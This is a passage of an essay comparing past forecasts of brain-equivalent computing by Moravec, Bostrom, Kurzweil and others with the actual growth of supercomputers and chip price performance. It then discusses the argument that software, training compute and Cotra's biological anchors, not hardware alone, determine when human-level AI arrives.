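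The roadmap's estimate is surprisingly accurate here, though partly by luck. Sandberg and Bostrom put a mouse brain at 0.1 per cent of the human number of synapses, which at level 5 means 10^19 FLOP/s. At that rate, Fugaku should simulate a mouse brain about 25 times slower than real time, close to the reported 32. But their figure implies about a trillion synapses in a whole mouse brain, and the simulated cortex had only 26 billion. The simulation therefore used roughly 50 times as much of the computer's capacity per synapse as the roadmap's estimate implies.

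### Memory and moving data

One reason for such overruns is that a computer's rated speed is how fast it could do arithmetic if the numbers were always ready, and in a brain simulation they often aren't. A spike may arrive at thousands of synapses, and the processor has to fetch the weight of each from memory to do only one or two operations with it. Many of the receiving neurons are stored on other parts of the machine, so the processors must also exchange messages about which neurons have fired, and some wait for the others before taking the next step.

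The K computer's simulation gives an idea of the size of the effect. The machine was rated at 11.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s and took 578 seconds to simulate one second, so it could have performed 6.5 × 10^18 FLOPs in that time. The roadmap allows ten FLOPs per synapse a thousand times a second, so the model's 5.4 trillion synapses should have needed only 5.4 × 10^16 FLOPs, about 1/120 of that capacity. Some of the difference could be extra arithmetic, since the model used four kinds of receptor, but much of it was probably time spent moving data.

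*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) also identified the speed of memory access and communication, along with memory size, as the bottleneck in simulating a human brain, rather than computation. To reduce the traffic, an algorithm assigned neurons to processors, keeping heavily connected groups together where possible. The model still ran at least 65 times slower than a brain.

Memory also limited how many synapses the model could have. Each of the 14,012 graphics processors had 16 gigabytes, about 224 terabytes in total, or less than five bytes per synapse. The human neocortex alone has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, more than three times as many as the model. Storing the synapses of a brain with 10^15 of them at the same density would take nearly 300,000 such processors, regardless of their speed.

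In 1998 Bostrom had concentrated on speed rather than memory, and the 2008 roadmap still treated processing as the more serious problem. It estimated that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes of memory needed for a spiking network or the 10,000 needed for level 5. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted that memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, while the time needed to access an item in memory took 18.9 years to improve as much. Computers could therefore hold larger models but would take longer to read through them. They suggested using many processors, each with its own memory, which is how the large simulations now work. This reduces the time needed to reach memory but requires more messages between processors.

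In one estimate in their appendix, Fiala measured the brain by this traffic instead of by arithmetic. He assumed that a computer would keep a record for each of 10^14 synapses, containing its state and the two neurons it joins, and update every record 100 times a second. He got 256,000 terabytes of data a second. A computer could meet a brain estimate in FLOP/s and still move data far more slowly than that.

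By 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues had concluded that memory capacity and the connections between processors, rather than processing power, were the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. They still considered the total requirement radically uncertain, and quoted the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. For storage they quoted a range of 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits, but the upper figure comes from a mistake in the roadmap's appendix. The model behind that figure has 10^11 neurons, with 10,000 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which comes to 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The listed figure is exactly 10^11 times larger, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

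These figures cover only running a finished model. Adjusting its parameters to match a real brain takes more computation, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much. They considered the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than the hardware. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to trace its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and its images fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes). Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce more than a million times as much data.

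## How fast hardware grew, and which forecasts it met

Around the turn of the century, Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil made forecasts about computer hardware. Bostrom's forecast for the fastest supercomputers came true on time. Moravec's forecast for a $1,000 computer also came true, though only barely if his figure is taken literally. Kurzweil's forecast for a $1,000 computer did not come true.

### The fastest machines

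The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year since 1993. A machine's score is the number of 64-bit FLOP/s it achieves while solving a very large set of linear equations, a test called High Performance Linpack (HPL).

In November 2004 the leading machine, IBM's BlueGene/L, scored 7 × 10^13. IBM then doubled its size, and in June 2005 it reached 1.37 × 10^14, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. It had passed Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 early in the 2004 to 2008 period Bostrom had predicted. Bostrom put its speed at 2.6 × 10^14 that October.

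The next two tenfold increases took about three years each. TOP500 (2008) announced that Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, had passed 10^15, and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in November 2011 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2011). Growth then slowed. TOP500 listed China's Sunway TaihuLight at 9.3 × 10^16 in June 2016, but no machine passed 10^17 until the American machine Summit reached 1.22 × 10^17 (TOP500, 2018).

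Summit reached Bostrom's upper estimate well within his range of 2015 to 2024. In 2000 he had forecast "before 2019", and Summit beat that by six months. The fastest computer did not reach his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 until 2020, when Fugaku took the lead with about 4 × 10^17. Frontier, in Tennessee, passed 10^18 in June 2022, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022).

LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, ranks first in TOP500 (2026) at 2.2 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the top ten did not change in the November edition.

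| Level passed | Date | Machine | FLOP/s on HPL | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Bostrom's starting point) | December 1997 | fastest supercomputer | 1.5 × 10^12 | |
| 10^14 | June 2005 | BlueGene/L | 1.37 × 10^14 | 14 months |
| 10^15 | June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10^15 | 12 months |
| 10^16 | November 2011 | K computer | 1.05 × 10^16 | 12 months |
| 10^17 | June 2018 | Summit | 1.22 × 10^17 | 22 months |
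| 10^18 | June 2022 | Frontier | 1.10 × 10^18 | 15 months |
| (latest list) | November 2026 | LineShine | 2.20 × 10^18 | 53 months |

Over the 29 years, speed doubled about every 17 months, within the 12 to 18 months that Bostrom assumed. But growth slowed during that period. Speed doubled every 13 months until late 2011 and every 23 months after that. If the slower pace had applied from the start, supercomputers would have reached 10^17 in about 2028 and Bostrom's forecast would have failed. He had warned that Moore's law would have little predictive power after about 2012, which was close to when growth slowed.

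The forecast he made in 2000 was right partly by luck, because two errors cancelled out. It relied on IBM's plan for a machine of 10^15 operations a second in about 2005, but the first such machine came three years late. He also assumed that speeds would then double every two years, but they doubled every 17 months over the next decade.

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2010. The K computer had half that speed in November 2011, so his forecast was at least a year or two early.

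Some of the growth came from bigger budgets. In 2000 Bostrom suggested asking what $100 million would buy. Fugaku cost around $1 billion, so $100 million bought roughly 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 2020. By that stricter test, hardware still fell short of the upper estimate two years after Summit had passed it.

The very slow growth since 2022 has a different cause. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to companies putting their hardware into AI data centres instead, as do the organisers of the ranking. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the organisers' estimate that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

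Those data centres don't appear on the list. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so Colossus 2 has a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21. That is nearly 200 times LineShine's best score with short numbers, although comparing a theoretical peak with a measured score overstates the gap. The growth of the largest computers has therefore slowed much less than the ranking suggests.

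### One machine, several speeds

Moravec counted instructions, the TOP500 counts 64-bit FLOPs, and makers of AI chips advertise operations on 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Whether a forecast was met can depend on which of these is used.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, converted Moravec's figure for AI Impacts. She used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to data on real computers:

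millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

Moravec's 100 million MIPS converts to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a third of what it would be if each instruction counted as one FLOP. The conversion formula is only a rough average.

Arithmetic is faster with shorter numbers because the circuits can be smaller and there is less data to move. On a test that lets machines do much of the work with short numbers, Frontier scored 6.9 × 10^18 in 2022, six times its 64-bit score. LineShine scored only 3.6 times its 64-bit score because it has no chips designed for short-number arithmetic.

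The gap is wider on AI chips. Nvidia's H200 performs 6.7 × 10^13 32-bit FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *Peak performance hardware on different precisions*. Its circuits for multiplying matrices perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 15 times as many, and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. These circuits speed up only programs that consist largely of matrix multiplication, such as neural networks.

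Numbers only a few bits long may be accurate enough to match a brain's computation. Moravec allowed one byte (8 bits) for each synapse, and Bostrom allowed 5 bits for each signal. Bostrom counted each bit as an operation, so a computer that handled a whole signal in one operation would need only a fifth of his unrounded figure, or 5 × 10^16 operations a second. TaihuLight had that speed in 2016.

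Computers also rarely reach their rated, or peak, speed. LineShine reaches 80 per cent of its peak on the HPL benchmark. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, has a slightly higher peak but reaches only 64 per cent of it.

HPL is an easy test in this respect, since a processor can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a harder test in which processors do little arithmetic on each number and spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. LineShine also holds the HPCG record, at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of its HPL score.

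Simulating a brain synapse by synapse, as the K computer's cerebellum model did, is more like HPCG than HPL. On HPCG, the fastest supercomputer of 2026 has only just reached Kurzweil's brain estimate and is well short of Bostrom's upper estimate. HPL is still the fairer standard for the forecasts, because the forecasters extrapolated headline speeds.

### Computing power per dollar

Forecasts for a $1,000 computer depend on price, and the measured price trend also varies with the unit. Epoch AI's latest estimate, in *Chip performance per dollar*, is that the performance AI companies get per dollar spent on chips has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 21 months. The uncertainty range is 36 to 66 per cent a year, or a doubling time of 16 to 27 months.

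Older studies found slower growth when they measured only one kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once) released between 2006 and 2021. The 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar of these GPUs doubled about every two and a half years.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) shows that the rate at which GPU computing became cheaper varied widely with the type of computing measured. At those rates, the price would fall to a tenth in 17 years for 32-bit computing, 10 years for 16-bit computing, and 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add", in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, found that the price of 32-bit computing on the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years,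 compared with every four years over the preceding quarter of a century.

| Period | What was measured, per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| about 25 years to the mid-2010s | FLOP/s | 14 months |
| 2011 to 2017 | 32-bit FLOP/s, cheapest hardware | 36 to 58 months |
| 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s, GPUs | 30 months |
| years before 2020 | 32-bit FLOP/s, GPUs | 61 months |
| years before 2020 | 16-bit FLOP/s, GPUs | 36 months |
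| years before 2020 | 16-bit fused multiply-add, GPUs | 18 months |
| since 2023 | all AI chips, adjusted for the length of the numbers | 21 months |

Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking from 12 months. It was longer than 12 months in all of these series, and for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it increased.

Growth slowed first in the speed of individual processors. For decades, smaller transistors switched faster without making the chip hotter, so each generation of chips ran existing programs more quickly. When this stopped in the mid-2000s, designers used the extra transistors to add more processing units, or cores. The K computer had about 700,000 cores, and LineShine has nearly 14 million, each running at only 1.55 billion cycles a second.

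In 2009 Moravec wrote, as quoted by Grace, that a home computer performed about 10,000 MIPS. In 1998 he had expected chips of over 100,000 MIPS within a decade. Growth from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 10,000 in 2009 is one doubling every 30 months. He now thought computers would take another 20 or 30 years to match the brain, which moved his forecast to between 2029 and 2039.

Intel's figures for 2004 to 2013 show a similar slowdown in speed gains, but perhaps not in performance per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Intel's consumer processors improved by 29 per cent a year, doubling every 33 months, while their prices fell by 42 per cent a year. Together, those rates would double performance per dollar every ten months. But economists usually adjust chip prices for quality, and if the 42 per cent already includes the gain in speed, performance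 per dollar doubled every 15 months.

The launch price of Nvidia's top data-centre chip also rose by 22.7 per cent a year between 2007 and 2025, or about fortyfold in total, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Chip speeds alone therefore overstate the growth in performance per dollar. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, because it is about 200 times as fast and costs five and a half times as much.

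Part of that gain comes from specialised circuits and shorter numbers, which *Increased Compute Efficiency* credits with up to a tenfold improvement in price performance. The numbers can't keep getting shorter for long. Three halvings take them from 32 bits to 4, and two more leave a single bit.

### What $1,000 bought

American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so adjusting for inflation raises the $1,000 in Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts to only about $1,600 in 2020 dollars and $2,000 in 2026 dollars.

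In September 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card for video games, went on sale for $699 with a peak of about 3 × 10^13 32-bit FLOP/s. At that price, $1,600 bought nearly 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about two thirds of Moravec's 10^14 and a three-hundredth of Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16. The V100, the AI chip in Carlsmith's 2020 comparison, cost $10,000 for about 10^14 FLOP/s, so $1,600 bought only 1.6 × 10^13.

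In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, with a peak of just over 10^14 32-bit FLOP/s. That matches Moravec's estimate almost exactly, at about the price he had in mind and in the middle of the decade he named. The result is close because the card still needs a computer around it and buyers often paid more than the list price. With Grace's conversion of his estimate to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, however, cheap hardware had already met the forecast comfortably by 2020.

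Moravec's 500 MIPS of 1998 converts to about 6 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^14 in 27 years took a doubling about every 18 months, slower than the 12 months he saw in the late 1990s but faster than his 2009 figures implied. This growth depended on GPUs. Ordinary processors had fallen far behind his trend, and his forecast for the 2020s would probably have failed if buyers had been limited to them. GPUs suit work that splits into many similar pieces, such as the image processing on which he based his brain estimate, so it seems fair to count them.

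Kurzweil's forecast was partly for neural-network chips, so an AI chip is a fairer test of it. Of the chips Epoch AI lists, Google's TPU v6e offers the most computation for the money, at 3.6 × 10^12 "bit-operations" a second per dollar. If a 16-bit operation counts as 16 of these, as the name suggests, then $2,000 buys 4.5 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, or 9 × 10^14 with 8-bit numbers. Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 is still 44 times the 16-bit rate and 22 times the 8-bit rate.

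He started from about 10^9 calculations a second per $1,000 in 1997 and assumed this would double every 12 months, which would have given about 5 × 10^17 by 2026. The actual doubling time was nearer 19 months. If price performance keeps improving at 49 per cent a year, $1,000 in the money of his day will buy 2 × 10^16 operations a second between about 2034 and 2036. It could buy 10^16, the lower estimate he used in 2005, in about 2032. These dates are generous to him because they use the best chip rather than the average one and leave out the price of the rest of the computer.

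### Hardware that costs no more than a person

Grace argued, against Moravec, that a computer could cost far more than $1,000 and still be worth using in place of a person. She calculated that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than it could earn. She thought someone would build such a system by the time the hardware had fallen to $1 million at the latest, because a machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about that much.

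This moves the threshold by a factor of a thousand, or a little over a decade on the trend she was using. It seems to be the better economic test, although it assumes the software exists and there is enough work to keep the machine running all day.

Grace estimated that one FLOP/s running for an hour cost about $10^-13 in 2015. The table compares her prices for running a brain with the cost of the same number of 16-bit operations on a TPU v6e. The TPU prices spread the cost of the chip over three years of constant use and leave out electricity and other equipment.

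| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Hourly price in 2015 | Hourly chip cost, TPU v6e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | half a cent |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | $1.70 |
| Roadmap, spiking network | 10^18 | $100,000 | $170 |
| Roadmap, electrical model of each cell | 10^22 | $1 billion | $1.7 million |
| Roadmap, also the cell's small molecules | 10^25 | $1 trillion | $1.7 billion |

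She had expected prices to keep falling tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost of running the spiking network down to $100 an hour in about 2027. The chips alone cost $170 an hour, so that forecast is nearly on schedule if we count 16-bit operations, but the price of 32-bit operations has fallen much more slowly. The table also shows that the result for Kurzweil's forecast depends on the budget used. A computer that meets his estimate of 10^16 costs far more than $1,000, but running it for an hour costs less than employing almost anyone in a rich country.

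Grace said that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". By Moravec's estimate, hardware that could match the brain became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009.

Later in 2015, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimated the cost of matching the brain's storage and communication. Storage of 10 to 100 terabytes would cost only $300 to $3,000, but communication would cost $200 million to $7 billion. Communication was measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer can follow links in a large network. Enough arithmetic to match the lowest estimate for the brain cost about $100,000, so a computer with enough FLOP/s for that estimate could have had less than a thousandth of the communication capacity needed.

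In *Human-level hardware timeline*, AI Impacts (2017) turned the uncertainty into probabilities. It defined human-level hardware as hardware that does as much computing as a brain at no greater cost than a person, and estimated a 30 per cent chance that it already existed, a 45 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25 per cent chance that it would come later. The calculation went as follows:

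1. The brain performs 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a range that AI Impacts got by estimating the brain's communication in TEPS and converting the result to FLOP/s.
2. A person costs about $100 an hour, so a computer that lasts three years can cost $2.6 million. To compete, it must therefore provide 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.
3. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar.
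4. Performance per dollar grows by 16 to 78 per cent a year.

The calculated date ranged from 14 years in the past, with the most favourable inputs, to 41 years in the future, with the least favourable. AI Impacts then repeated the calculation using probability distributions that gave some weight to a much wider range of brain estimates, and got the 30 per cent figure. The group said it was not confident in these numbers.

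If the narrower estimates of brain computation are right, hardware that matches the brain at human cost has probably already arrived. The TPU v6e provides about 2 × 10^11 16-bit operations a second per dollar, which is above the top of the range in step 2. Most of the remaining doubt is about how much computation the brain does, since an estimate of 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s would mean that such hardware is still decades away.

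### The forecasts against the record

In the table below, supercomputer results are HPL scores. The $1,000 machines cost the equivalent of $1,000 at the time of the forecast. The shortfalls are for the end of 2026, and those for Kurzweil's neural-network machines and the roadmap's $1 million computer are based on the best-value AI chip using low-precision arithmetic.

| Forecast | Required speed, operations/s | Machine | Date due | Result |
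|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | met, June 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | met, June 2018 (2020 for the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17) |
| Bostrom, 2000 | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | before 2019 | met, June 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | supercomputer | about 2010 | late, half the speed in November 2011 |
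| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | met by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | the 2020s | met about 2025, or by 2020 after converting MIPS to FLOP/s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer for neural networks | about 2020, then about 2023 | missed, 20 to 50 times too slow |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | ordinary $1,000 computer | 2025 | missed, about 200 times too slow even with a graphics card |
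| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | 2025, or about 2020 with special chips and borrowed power | missed, 10 to 30 times too slow |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 | $1 million computer | 2019 or 2042, depending on the trend | first date missed, 3 to 4 times too slow with 16-bit numbers |

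## The objection that hardware alone does not date human-level AI

In June 2018 the fastest supercomputer passed Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computation, but it still couldn't do most of what an ordinary office worker does. People who call the early forecasts too optimistic usually have this shortfall in mind. They may accept every hardware date and still object that a fast computer does nothing useful until somebody has the right program for it.

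### Speed without a program

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, made this objection in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000. He accepted the hardware trend and thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he argued that programmers did not seem to write much better software as computers got faster, and he called this "the Great Shame of computer science".

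His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. In about 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, he had to let it run overnight. In the Edge essay he gave several reasons. Doubling a problem's size usually makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so the processor had to wait for data. Large programs also accumulate old code that doesn't quite fit with the new, and software tends to fail completely where a living thing would keep working imperfectly.

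Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Some of his colleagues hoped that a large enough neural network would one day rewrite its own software, but he answered in the Edge essay that in every known example, things that can change quickly can't change very much. Bacteria soon evolve resistance to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

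In *Why robots won't rule the world*, published the same year, Malcolm (2000) dismissed the idea of a robot takeover as silly. Carlsmith cites Malcolm, Lanier and a later book by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, for the basic point that doing what a brain does takes more than hardware.

When Russell wrote in 2019, the largest machines had reached several of the brain estimates. According to Blinkist's *Human Compatible Book Summary*, he accepted that the Summit supercomputer slightly exceeded the brain's raw power. The Next Web's *Human Compatible* (2020) quotes his conclusion that "speed alone won't give us AI", since a faster computer with a flawed program just gives the wrong answer sooner. He thought machines still lacked a way to discover useful high-level actions for themselves. For example, a programmer can reward a robot for keeping its head far from the ground,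 but the robot should find out for itself that standing up is worth doing because it makes walking and reaching possible.

Russell also wrote that faster machines had mainly shortened experiments, which sped up research. Moravec had said much the same in the 1970s, when he was waiting hours for each test of his robot's vision. Both thought faster computers speed up the search for the right program, but they disagreed about how much of the delay in achieving human-level AI was due to slow computers.

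The objection shows that a hardware date isn't a date for human-level AI. Forecasters need a separate argument to estimate how long the software will take, which could be a year or a century.

### What the forecasters said about software

The forecasters knew this, and mostly gave later dates for AI than for hardware. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* in 1999 that machines performing 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s, so his forecast left 20 years or more for the work beyond hardware.

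Moravec still believed that hardware determined how fast AI advanced. In 1998 Hanson asked him why anyone should think so. Many AI researchers had avoided vision and speech because those fields needed fast machines, and had chosen problems where they thought programs failed for lack of knowledge, which faster chips don't supply. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that reproducing it would require trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

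Hanson then asked whether faster computers would help anyone collect those terabytes. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got enormous machines overnight. But he thought that under the conditions of the time, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

He supported this with a small model in which each of a thousand researchers costs $100,000 a year, and so does each researcher's computer. The computers start at 100 MIPS and double in speed every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. He then supposed that funders dismissed some researchers and divided the same computer budget among the rest.

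| Researchers | Computer budget for each, per year | Human-level AI possible in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | year 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | year 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | year 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | year 14 |

Dismissing 99 per cent of the researchers brings the date forward by only six years. Moravec doubted that the remaining ten researchers could do the work at all, because discoveries depend partly on luck, which "depends on having enough lottery tickets".

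But the model assumes an answer to Hanson's question, because in every row AI arrives as soon as the computers are fast enough, provided that the researchers have the program ready. Hanson pointed out that a complete model would also need to include how many experiments are required and how that number depends on people and machines. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

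Moravec had a reason to think the number of experiments was manageable. By his count, evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", and engineers had already repeated much of its progress. But that upper limit is far too high to be used to predict whether the work would take 20 years or 200.

The model's date has now passed, since year 20 was 2017 if 1998 was year 1. By 2020 a $10,000 chip performed about 10^14 FLOP/s, so a computer well within the budget was fast enough by Moravec's estimate, but nobody had a program with full human abilities to run on it. If "the pacing factor" meant that AI arrives with the hardware, it was wrong, though Moravec's own date of 2050 suggests he never quite meant that.

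Moravec's weaker claim, that AI improves as researchers get faster machines, held up much better. *On AI and Compute*, a post from March 2019, reports OpenAI's finding that the computation used in the biggest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a period of rapid progress. The post also cites Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), who found that over the history of AI, simple methods using ever more computation had generally beaten methods built on human expertise. This is roughly what Moravec would have predicted, though it doesn't prove that computers caused the progress, since algorithms were improving too.

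Bostrom guessed that neuroscience would supply the brain's basic principles by about 2012. He suspected that the brain uses perhaps only two or three learning rules, and that researchers were close to finding them. Cameras, microphones and a robot body could supply the experience to learn from.

By 2012, neuroscience had not supplied the learning rule that Bostrom expected from it. He reported in 2005 and 2008 that there had been no major breakthrough in general AI. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks soon took over much of the field. AlexNet had about 650,000 artificial neurons. Its developers trained it by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce that error. In 1998 Bostrom had written that backpropagation worked well only for networks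 of up to a few thousand neurons and "doesn't scale well". He was right to expect progress from learning in large networks, but wrong about where the learning rule would come from.

Kurzweil gave the software question a chapter of his 2005 book. He answered that scientists would reverse engineer the brain, scanning it in ever finer detail, modelling one region after another, and using the models as designs for AI. He expected models of all the main regions by the late 2020s. That deadline is close, and the most detailed scans still cover only about a cubic millimetre of human brain. His date of 2029 for human-level AI could still be about right, but reverse engineering is unlikely to be the reason.

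### Training compute

The method that worked was training, which doesn't require programmers to write the rules that the finished network follows. Carlsmith explains that training turns computation, data and other resources into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make.

This makes part of the software problem measurable. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to produce a model. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, played nearly 5 million games against itself in training.

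Moravec noticed in 1998 that programs that learned were replacing hand-written ones as computers got faster. The first good programs for reading printed text ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-built shape detectors. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

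Moravec expected robot makers to train their programs on big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and then copy the result into every robot they sold. If the robot's computer ran at his brain estimate of 10^14 operations a second, the factory's would run at 10^17 and perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. Moravec didn't do this calculation or adjust his dates for it, but the result is close to the figure that later forecasters used as a starting point.

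The same arithmetic explains why the computation needed for training grows so quickly. A model ten times as large takes about ten times the computation for each example, and it usually needs more examples. If it needs ten times as many, training takes about 100 times the computation. Lanier's complaint about programs that slow down as their problems grow also applies to training, but here buyers have been willing to pay for the extra computation.

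### The lifetime comparison

A person also needs something like training, which suggests a way to estimate how much is enough. Carlsmith's review concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not sufficient to match the brain, given the right software. Someone aged 30 has been alive for about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

If an artificial network could learn as efficiently as a child, 10^24 operations should be enough to train it to an adult's abilities. The calculation gives no reason to believe that a network can learn that efficiently, and it leaves out whatever evolution built into the child's brain before birth.

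*On AI and Compute* used 10^16 operations a second for 18 years, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations, rounded up to 10^25. Ryan Carey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed this 18-year milestone along with a more cautious one. A person would need about 300 years to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played before it overtook its predecessor. If machines learn everything that slowly, they would need 300 years of brain computation, or about 10^26 operations.

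Training AlphaGo Zero had taken about 10^23 operations in 2017. The post predicted that somebody would reach the 18-year milestone within five years even if growth slowed, and that developers would then be waiting for better algorithms. Carey's colleague Ben Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. He argued that if recent achievements had required such large increases in computation, the algorithms must be worse than people had thought, and progress would slow when budgets stopped growing. The disagreement was partly about how impressive AI already was, which nobody had a good way to measure. One commenter said that a blackbird, which finds its way around the real world without playing millions of practice rounds, was far more impressive than a program that plays board games.

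### Cotra's reference points

The most detailed forecast from training compute is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which draws on the analysis of Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra started from an estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16 FLOP/s for running the finished model, since human designs may be less efficient than a brain.

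The harder step is estimating the compute needed to train a model from the compute needed to run it. Cotra multiplied the model's operations per second by the number of training examples and by the time the model has to run on each example before it gets feedback on its performance. She called this time the horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to manage a company might have to run for months first. She didn't know which kind of training would be necessary, so she gave weight to several possibilities.

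| Reference point | What it assumes | Approximate training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 10^24 upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | feedback after hours or days | 10^33 | 30% |
| Long horizon | feedback after months or years | 10^36 | 15% |
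| Genome | as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, with slow feedback | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | all the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all these figures were too low.

A model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would take 10^17 seconds to use 10^33 FLOP. That is about three billion years of experience, compared with 30 years for a person. Going from 10^24 to 10^33 FLOP takes 30 doublings, or 45 years at one every 18 months. The hundredfold difference between Moravec's 1988 brain estimate and Cotra's amounts to fewer than seven doublings. The uncertainty in her forecast is therefore mostly about how machines learn rather than about the brain.

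To turn these amounts into dates, she estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and how much a company or government would be willing to spend. At 2020 prices, a $10,000 chip that performed 10^14 FLOP/s for three years delivered about 10^18 operations per dollar. Training with 10^24 operations would have cost about $1 million in chips, and training with 10^33 would have cost more than ten times the yearly output of the world economy. Her median date was around 2050.

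In 2022 Cotra moved her forecast to about 2040, for reasons that had little to do with her estimate of the brain's computation. She was now using a somewhat lower bar, AI that could automate research and development, and she found short horizons more plausible than before. Progress had also been faster than she expected.

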